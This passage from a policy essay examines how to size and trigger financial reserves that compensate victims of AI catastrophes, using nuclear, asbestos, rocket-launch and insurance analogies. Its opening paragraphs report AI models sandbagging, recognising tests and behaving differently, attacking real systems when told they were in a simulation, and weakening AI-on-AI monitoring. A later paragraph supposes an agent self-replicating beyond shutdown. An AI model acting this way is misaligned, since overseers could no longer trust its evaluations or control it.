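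This problem should affect tests of what a model can do, such as helping to design a virus, less than tests of how it chooses to behave. But models may also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than they can. Sweta Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that a model might sandbag by its own choice or because people told it to. Anthropic also accepts that its methods for measuring test awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

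Test awareness can also push the result the other way. Some Claude models attacked real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. A model might similarly fail a hacking test because it thinks nobody can get hurt, although it would be more careful elsewhere. Its developer would then have to fund a reserve it might not need.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the AISI incident, but they disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the newer models detected that they were being tested. If a levy fell when a model's behaviour improved, a discount worth billions could depend on which explanation was right.

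Monitoring models in real use is an alternative, but that may be getting harder too. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers commonly use one AI system to check another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, but several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. A trigger based on what monitors catch could therefore become less reliable as models become more capable.

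### Holding the money first and paying later

Reti and Weil suggest combining two of the triggers. A specified technical failure would move the bond's money into escrow, and the victims would receive it once a court confirmed that the developer was liable.

The investors' money is already in a separate vehicle, so the first step, escrow, mainly stops the vehicle from returning it when the bond expires. That would solve the problem of the bond that ended on 31 August only if someone detected the failure before that date. The trigger should also be a real-world event, because a model could behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

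The second step avoids paying victims and then losing in court, as could have happened if an AI fund had copied the Credit Suisse decision. It also gives a judge time to work out what part several models and a criminal each played. But victims would wait as long as under a trigger based only on court awards.

Requiring both steps also makes it more likely that victims get nothing. Suppose the technical measurement detects 80 per cent of real catastrophes, and courts find the developer liable in 70 per cent of them. The table assumes that these two outcomes are independent.

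| What releases the money | Share of catastrophes in which victims are paid | When they are paid |
|---|---|---|
| The measured event alone | 80% | Within weeks |
| A court finding alone | 70% | After years |
| Both, as Reti and Weil suggest | 56% | After years |
| Either one | 94% | Within weeks in most cases |

Paying out when either condition is met would be best for victims, but investors would also pay for every false alarm, and there could be many. If unauthorised entry into an outside system counted as the technical failure, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would all have met that condition in 2026 without a catastrophe. Even under the two-step design, each false alarm could lock up the investors' money while a court investigated. If developers had to keep paying the $50 million a year in coupons that Reti and Weil expect, a three-year freeze would cost them $150 million.

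A compromise would be to pay victims a fifth of the money when the measured event occurs and the rest after a court finding. With $500 million of bonds, victims would get $100 million within weeks for medical care and housing, and would keep it even if the developer later won in court. If this added a 3 per cent chance each year of paying out a fifth of the money on a false alarm, the investors' expected loss would rise from 2 per cent a year to 2.6 per cent. At Reti and Weil's risk multiples of 4 to 6, the coupon would rise from 10–14 per cent to about 13–18 per cent. That is a large increase, but without the early payment victims might wait many years for any money.

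## How to estimate the size of a reserve

A reserve that is too small can't fully compensate victims, even if its trigger works perfectly. A court can assess the damage after a catastrophe, but anyone setting money aside beforehand has to estimate how much to collect.

### Three measures of a loss

Suppose a model has a 0.4 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and otherwise causes none. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage, or $400 million a year. That is a sensible basis for a yearly levy, but a fund of $400 million would cover only 0.4 per cent of the damage.

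Insurance regulators worry more about bad years than average ones. In the European Union, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 loss, an amount that its losses have only a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding in a year. This works fairly well for a company with thousands of policies. But the AI developer's 1-in-200 loss is zero, because nothing goes wrong in 99.6 per cent of years. If the risk rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, the figure would jump to $100 billion.

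The average loss over the worst 0.5 per cent of years is less erratic than the 1-in-200 loss, and a much better guide for rare catastrophes. The developer causes $100 billion of damage in four-fifths of those years, so the average is $80 billion. Swiss insurance regulators use a similar measure, averaged over the worst 1 per cent of years.

No measure helps with a danger nobody has thought of. Trout finds that life insurers, who must allow for pandemics under European rules, came through COVID-19 fairly well, while property insurers lost heavily on lockdowns they had not foreseen.

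### What four quiet years prove

No AI catastrophe of the size these reserves are meant for has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT's launch, but this is little evidence about the yearly risk. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)^4, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 53 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only yearly probabilities above about 53 per cent.

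The true figure may be lower, but any grounds for confidence that it is must come from somewhere other than the loss record. Ruling out a probability of 0.5 per cent in the same way would take about 600 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

### Why the largest losses matter so much

The size of a catastrophe is as uncertain as its probability. Insurers often describe large losses with a Pareto distribution. If every catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, the chance that one costs more than *x* billion dollars is

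(1/*x*)^α

The number α is called the tail index, and the lower it is, the more common huge losses are. At an index of 1, one catastrophe in ten costs more than $10 billion and one in a hundred costs more than $100 billion.

| Tail index | Average loss | Loss that one catastrophe in 200 exceeds | Average of the losses beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | $14 billion | $28 billion |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | $34 billion | $103 billion |
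| 1.1 | $11 billion | $124 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 1 | Infinite | $200 billion | Infinite |
| 0.55 | Infinite | $15 trillion | Infinite |

These figures are per catastrophe, so they match the yearly measures only if one catastrophe happens each year. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5 per cent a year and the index were 1.5, the expected loss would be $150 million a year and the 1-in-200 loss about $4.6 billion.

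Losses from nuclear accidents fit a curve with an infinite average. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and estimated a tail index of about 0.55 for those after 1980. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the damage in the whole collection, so an average loss calculated in 2010, the year before the accident, would have been far too low.

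Real damage is finite, but the estimate depends on the maximum loss the analyst assumes. With a tail index of 0.55, the average catastrophe costs about $140 billion if damage is capped at $10 trillion, and about $390 billion if it is capped at $100 trillion. Leung and colleagues include a bounded maximum loss among the conditions that make a risk insurable, and the worst AI catastrophes arguably don't meet that condition.

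Limiting what the reserve pays makes its size much easier to estimate. If a fund pays at most $100 billion per catastrophe, the average payment is $2.8 billion at a tail index of 1.5, $4.7 billion at 1.1 and about $16 billion at 0.55. These figures still differ by a factor of almost six, but all are finite. Victims or the government bear any damage above the limit.

### Learning from smaller incidents

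Smaller AI incidents could help make up for the lack of data on catastrophic losses, since there are many more of them. If 20 incidents a year each cause more than $1 million of damage, and losses follow a Pareto curve with an index of 1, one incident should pass $1 billion about every 50 years. With an index of 1.5, the interval would be almost 1,600 years, and with an index of 0.7, only about six. Insurers would need data on a great many incidents to determine which curve fits.

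The largest accidents may be too extreme to fit the same curve as smaller ones. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that this is true of the very largest nuclear accidents, which it calls "dragon kings". Once a release of radiation passes a certain size, it seems to run out of control. An AI agent that copied itself faster than anyone could shut it down might do the same, and an estimate of the danger based on contained break-ins would then be too low.

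An agency that cut its AI reserve because minor failures had become cheaper could be making a mistake. Wheatley and colleagues found that the cost of a typical nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after 1980, while extremely expensive accidents became a larger share of the total. Part of the change may be that the industry started reporting more small accidents.

### Nuclear engineers' estimates against the record

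Nuclear engineers use fault trees to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. They list the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate the chance of each failure, and combine the results. If a cooling pump and its backup each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But if a flood that disables both pumps comes once in 1,000 years, the chance of losing both is about 11 times as high. A similar shared failure happened at Fukushima, where the tsunami knocked out most of the plant's emergency generators.

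Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared such estimates for nuclear reactors with the accident record. Typical estimates of core damage ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Reactors worldwide had accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation, so even the highest of those estimates implied only about one such accident. There had been three to five, depending on how one counts Fukushima's reactors. For large releases of radiation, the same approach implied 0.1 events, but two to four had occurred.

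Sornette and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions, so they also studied 99 nuclear incidents of all sizes. They found that older, widely used risk curves had underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Specialists in fault trees reply that the method is sound but that analysts often leave out floods, earthquakes and other outside events. That defence is fair, but a reserve based on those estimates would still have been too small.

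According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The US government's main fault-tree study had estimated a rate 50 times lower, once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual accidents that found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

The insurers' estimate looks less accurate against the worldwide record. Three to five accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years is roughly one per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, which lies between the two estimates. The insurers were too pessimistic by a factor of about 5 to 12, and the government study was too optimistic by a factor of about 4 to 10. Reactors became safer after 1981, so the insurers' estimate may have been closer to the true rate for the plants they covered at the time. Their policies also had limits, which capped their losses if the estimate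 was wrong.

A fault tree would be harder to draw for a general-purpose AI model than for a reactor, because engineers can list a reactor's pumps and valves, but a developer may discover some of a model's abilities only after release. The method could still help with narrower questions, such as how a thief might steal a model.

### Setting a sum for each rocket launch

American rocket companies already have to arrange money in advance for an accident that has probably never happened in the form regulators imagine. Before each licensed launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates a maximum probable loss. For damage to the public, this is the amount that losses have no more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding. The company must then buy insurance for that amount or show that it could pay, up to a legal maximum of $500 million. Congress can provide money for claims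 above the required cover, up to a further limit.

The FAA's standard is far stricter than the 1-in-200 rule. Even with 200 launches a year, losses should exceed the FAA's figures only about once in 50,000 years. But that assumes the calculation is right, and the legal maximum for required cover can be lower than the calculated loss.

The FAA knows a rocket's route, how much fuel it carries and how many people live below, so it can estimate where debris would fall and multiply the likely casualties by a cost for each. Even this fairly mechanical estimate went out of date. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the FAA was still valuing each casualty at $3 million, a figure it had used since 1988.

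An AI agency could copy the arrangement by setting a sum for each major model before release. The agency would have much less information to base the sum on, because nobody knows who will use a model or for what. It would be falsely precise to claim that a loss had only a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding $20 billion. But the agency could also copy the legal maximum, which keeps the required sum within the coverage that companies can buy.

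### Asbestos and the cost of starting too low

Insurers that sold ordinary liability policies in the mid-twentieth century did not expect to pay asbestos claims decades later. In 2001, the rating agency AM Best estimated that American insurers' asbestos losses would eventually reach $65 billion, and by 2017 it had raised the estimate to $100 billion. Travelers, one of the largest insurers, added about $2.9 billion to its asbestos reserves after a review in 2002, and two decades later it was still adding more than $200 million in a typical year.

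The insurers kept underestimating their asbestos losses for several reasons. Asbestos can cause cancer 20 to 50 years after a worker breathes it in, so claims arrived long after insurers had collected the premiums. Courts made it easier for victims to collect, sometimes from every policy a company had held over decades. When the main manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies with weaker links to asbestos, whose insurers had expected few claims.

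AI losses could grow for the same legal reasons. Trout and colleagues note that one appeal court ruling or new law could raise the losses of many AI companies at once, and that unforeseen legal changes helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. But they think AI has an advantage over asbestos because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months and can patch flaws quickly. This argument is convincing for models that developers run on their own computers, but less so for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the old copies still in use.

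### Writing the catastrophe first

If history and engineering both fail, analysts can start with stories. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Their method tries to move events from the last group into the second, and then puts numbers on them:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe.
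2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost.
3. The agency multiplies the two figures and adds the result to its total for other catastrophes.
4. It publishes the story and the new total, then starts on another story.

In one example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist asks an AI model for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials of it in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the city closes the system. If underwriters expected such an attack once in 500 years at a cost of $10 billion, it would add $20 million a year to the expected loss. The frequency and cost here are illustrative, since Carpenter and colleagues give no dollar estimate for AI.

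The best part of the design is that the underwriters do not write the stories. A writer has a strong incentive to make a story frightening, and a separate underwriter can more easily call it far-fetched. The detail in the stories also helps, because it shows where someone could have stopped the attack. A government might learn from the subway story to watch laboratory supplies, even if the cost estimate was useless.

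The method has a serious weakness as a way to set a sum, because Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors average out to zero. They admit that without a real catastrophe there is no "reality check". If every underwriter underestimates how fast a virus would spread, 50 stories will repeat the same mistake. The model also assumes a finite average loss, which is doubtful given the nuclear figures. It treats catastrophes as independent, although several attacks might follow the discovery of one flaw.

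The US Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise already estimates the costs of imagined attacks, but not their probabilities. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report that at least 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond, and that the entire terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Estimated losses from one imagined attack on nuclear plants passed $240 billion. Carpenter et al. accept that an AI version would be harder, since most of these scenarios are set in a single place and an AI catastrophe might spread much further. Trying it still seems clearly worthwhile, given how little the terrorism programme costs.

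### Paying experts to be honest

To encourage honest answers, the survey behind Trout's fee on training runs uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer then scores

ln(actual share of people who gave it / share that people predicted)

Suppose the organisers ask experts whether a training run of a certain size has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster. Forty per cent say yes, but the typical prediction was that 25 per cent would. Each "yes" scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. The organisers pay the experts according to their scores, with a further reward for good predictions.

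Experts should do better by answering honestly, because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who privately considers the risk high will expect more people to say yes than the group as a whole predicts, so saying yes looks like the better choice. But Trout notes that this works only if the expert also expects enough of the others to answer honestly.

A developer that has to pay the fee has a reason to understate the risk. If the fee is based on the average of 50 answers, and would be $100 million if the developer and 49 experts all said 1 in 10,000, the developer would save $2 million by saying zero. Its reward for honesty would have to exceed $2 million to outweigh that, and paying everyone that much could use up the whole fee. Trout's cheaper suggestion is to ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. The developer could then affect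 only its rivals' fees, which might tempt it to exaggerate the risk.

Trout would limit the damage by giving independent experts a large majority, fining collusion and rewarding whistleblowers. These precautions are sensible, and Trout accepts that the survey needs more testing. But the method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so if they honestly share a mistaken belief that a disaster is almost impossible, they will still collect their rewards and the fee will be too low.

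### What AI catastrophe models can do so far

Modelling companies such as Verisk and Moody's simulate thousands of hurricanes or earthquakes to estimate insurers' losses. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that the mathematics for doing the same with AI is mature, including formulas for how often bad outcomes coincide. But there is no history of AI catastrophes to fit these formulas to. The only substitutes the paper finds are similar events such as cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates.

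How often losses coincide can matter more than anything else in the model. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of facing $20 billion in claims. The group's expected loss is $1 billion a year, whether or not they fail together. But the 1-in-200 loss is $20 billion if their failures are independent and $100 billion if one flaw would hit all five at once. A mutual insurer that wrongly assumed independence could hold only a fifth of what it needed.

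Trout and colleagues say that little work has been done to estimate catastrophic AI losses. They say nobody systematically tracks what percentage of AI agents depend on the same few model providers, cloud companies or data sources. They want modellers to describe specific AI catastrophes, estimate the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 loss, and trace how damage would spread from one company to another. For now, insurers mostly avoid having to estimate these losses by excluding shared failures from coverage and keeping coverage limits low.

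For ordinary failures, the same report suggests using tests instead of loss records. Suppose tests show that an AI agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, at an average cost of $5,000, and a customer runs 10 million tasks a year. The expected loss is $5 million. The insurer might increase this by 20 per cent for a risky industry, then increase the result by 50 per cent for the chance that many customers have failures at once, bringing the total to $9 million. With a profit margin of 10 per cent, the premium is $10 million.

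The insurer can base most of that calculation on things it can measure, but not the 50 per cent figure. This matters because the estimate for a catastrophe reserve depends almost entirely on the chance of many failures at once.

Insurers have modelled cyber catastrophes for much longer, but their results are still hard to compare. These are four of the estimates Trout collected.

| Year | What the estimate covers | Amount |
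|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1-in-100 economic loss, financial companies worldwide | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | Insured losses in chosen scenarios, United States | $23.8 billion |
| 2023 | 1-in-250 insured loss, United States | $30 billion |
| 2023 | Economic losses over five years in chosen scenarios, United States | $1.1 trillion |

Trout thinks much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, and the two estimates of American insured losses are indeed close, but that may only be because modellers share assumptions. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, so a forecast of $30 billion is still untested. A law that required developers to fund "the cost of a severe AI incident" would let them choose among figures as far apart as these. The law would have to specify whose losses count, over how many years and at what probability.

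### Who wants a low estimate, and who a high one

Developers gain most directly from a low estimate because it means a smaller reserve and a smaller levy. Governments that want AI companies to build in their country may accept a low estimate too. Insurers seeking new customers can also have a reason to estimate low, since they collect premiums before they pay claims. The accounting researcher Kathy Petroni found in 1992 that financially weak American insurers were more likely to understate what they would owe, presumably because an honest figure would have attracted regulators' attention.

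A more mixed group gains from a high estimate. Victims would have more money available to them. Investors in catastrophe bonds would earn higher coupons, and companies that offer AI insurance or safety audits could sell more. Regulators usually get more blame for a fund that runs out than for one that holds too much. A rich developer might also prefer a high figure if every developer had to meet it, because a $10 billion reserve would hurt a startup far more.

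Estimates seem more likely to be too low than too high, because developers have the best information about their models and the most money for lobbying. Evidence from nuclear power also points to underestimation. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* notes that the nuclear industry's claims about risk are consistently much lower than past accidents suggest.

The agency could test estimates by making people back them with money. If a developer says the agency's probability is ten times too high, the agency could let it look for an independent insurer willing to provide the same cover at a tenth of the price. If the developer could not find one, it would have to fund the official sum. This would not work for amounts that no insurer will cover at any price, but it would expose some bad arguments about smaller amounts.

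### A fixed sum or regular revisions

A legislature could write a fixed figure into law, say $50 billion, so that developers would know what they owed and victims would know how much was available. But if the right figure were $5 billion, the extra $45 billion would cost developers $3.6 billion a year in lost returns until the legislature changed the law. If the right figure were $500 billion, the fund would look adequate but cover only a tenth of the damage. Legislatures and regulators can be slow to correct such numbers, as the FAA's $3 million casualty figure shows.

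The alternative is to start with a small reserve and revise it. Suppose the reserve starts at $2 billion and an agency reviews it every year, at most doubling or halving it each time. If the agency soon concludes that $50 billion is right, it will need five reviews to reach that amount. Developers would lose only $160 million in returns in the first year, instead of the $4 billion they would lose by starting at $50 billion, but the fund would hold only $8 billion if a catastrophe happened after two reviews.

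A yearly review may also be too slow. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents would be completing tasks eight times longer by the next review. Trout's 2024 scheme has the same problem, since it repeats the survey at regular intervals, perhaps yearly, and keeps the fee scale fixed in between. It would make more sense to review the sum whenever a developer releases a much more capable model, and at least once a year.

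The rule also has to specify what justifies changing the reserve. Developers will argue after every year without a catastrophe that the reserve should shrink. If it fell by 10 per cent each time, ten such years would cut it by about 65 per cent. Yet even if the true risk were 5 per cent a year, the chance of ten such years in a row would be about 60 per cent. Better reasons would be new test results, a change in liability law, or a shift in how many companies depend on the same model.

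Starting with a small reserve is therefore reasonable only if the law makes increases nearly automatic. Otherwise the agency would have to win a political fight against companies that grow richer every year each time it wanted more money. When their estimates rose, the asbestos insurers could draw on profits from other business, which a young AI developer might not have.

### Which kind of reserve suffers more from a mistake

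Suppose the right reserve is $20 billion. One law requires a developer to hold the full sum from the start, and another requires it only after the developer meets a danger trigger. The developer meets the trigger after six years, and a catastrophe happens four years later. As before, lost returns are $80 million a year for each $1 billion held in reserve.

| Mistake | Fund held from the start | Fund with a danger trigger |
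|---|---|---|
| Sum set at $40 billion | $16 billion in needless lost returns | $6.4 billion in needless lost returns |
| Sum set at $10 billion | Victims are $10 billion short | Victims are $10 billion short |
| Trigger fails to detect the danger | No effect | Victims are $20 billion short |

Overestimating the reserve is worse for an advance fund than for a trigger-based one, because the extra money is set aside for longer. Underestimating it harms both equally. But a trigger-based fund also depends on an estimate of the level at which the danger begins, and a mistake there can leave victims without compensation.

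If the agency doubles the sum to be safe, it also doubles what a developer saves by weakening the test, which can make the trigger less reliable. The advance fund doesn't have this problem, although its developer would still lobby for a smaller sum.

The agency can revise a trigger-based sum on paper for six years at no cost to the developer, and it will know more about the models by the time the money is due. An advance fund requires the developer to set money aside while the agency still knows little, but the developer can top up the fund over several years while its finances are healthy. If the agency discovers an underestimate only after the trigger, the developer may have a few months to raise another $10 billion, just as investors learn that its model is dangerous.

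A government that relied on a loss trigger would avoid most of this estimating. It would still have to estimate how much the developers could pay in the months after a catastrophe, and past experience offers no better basis for that estimate.
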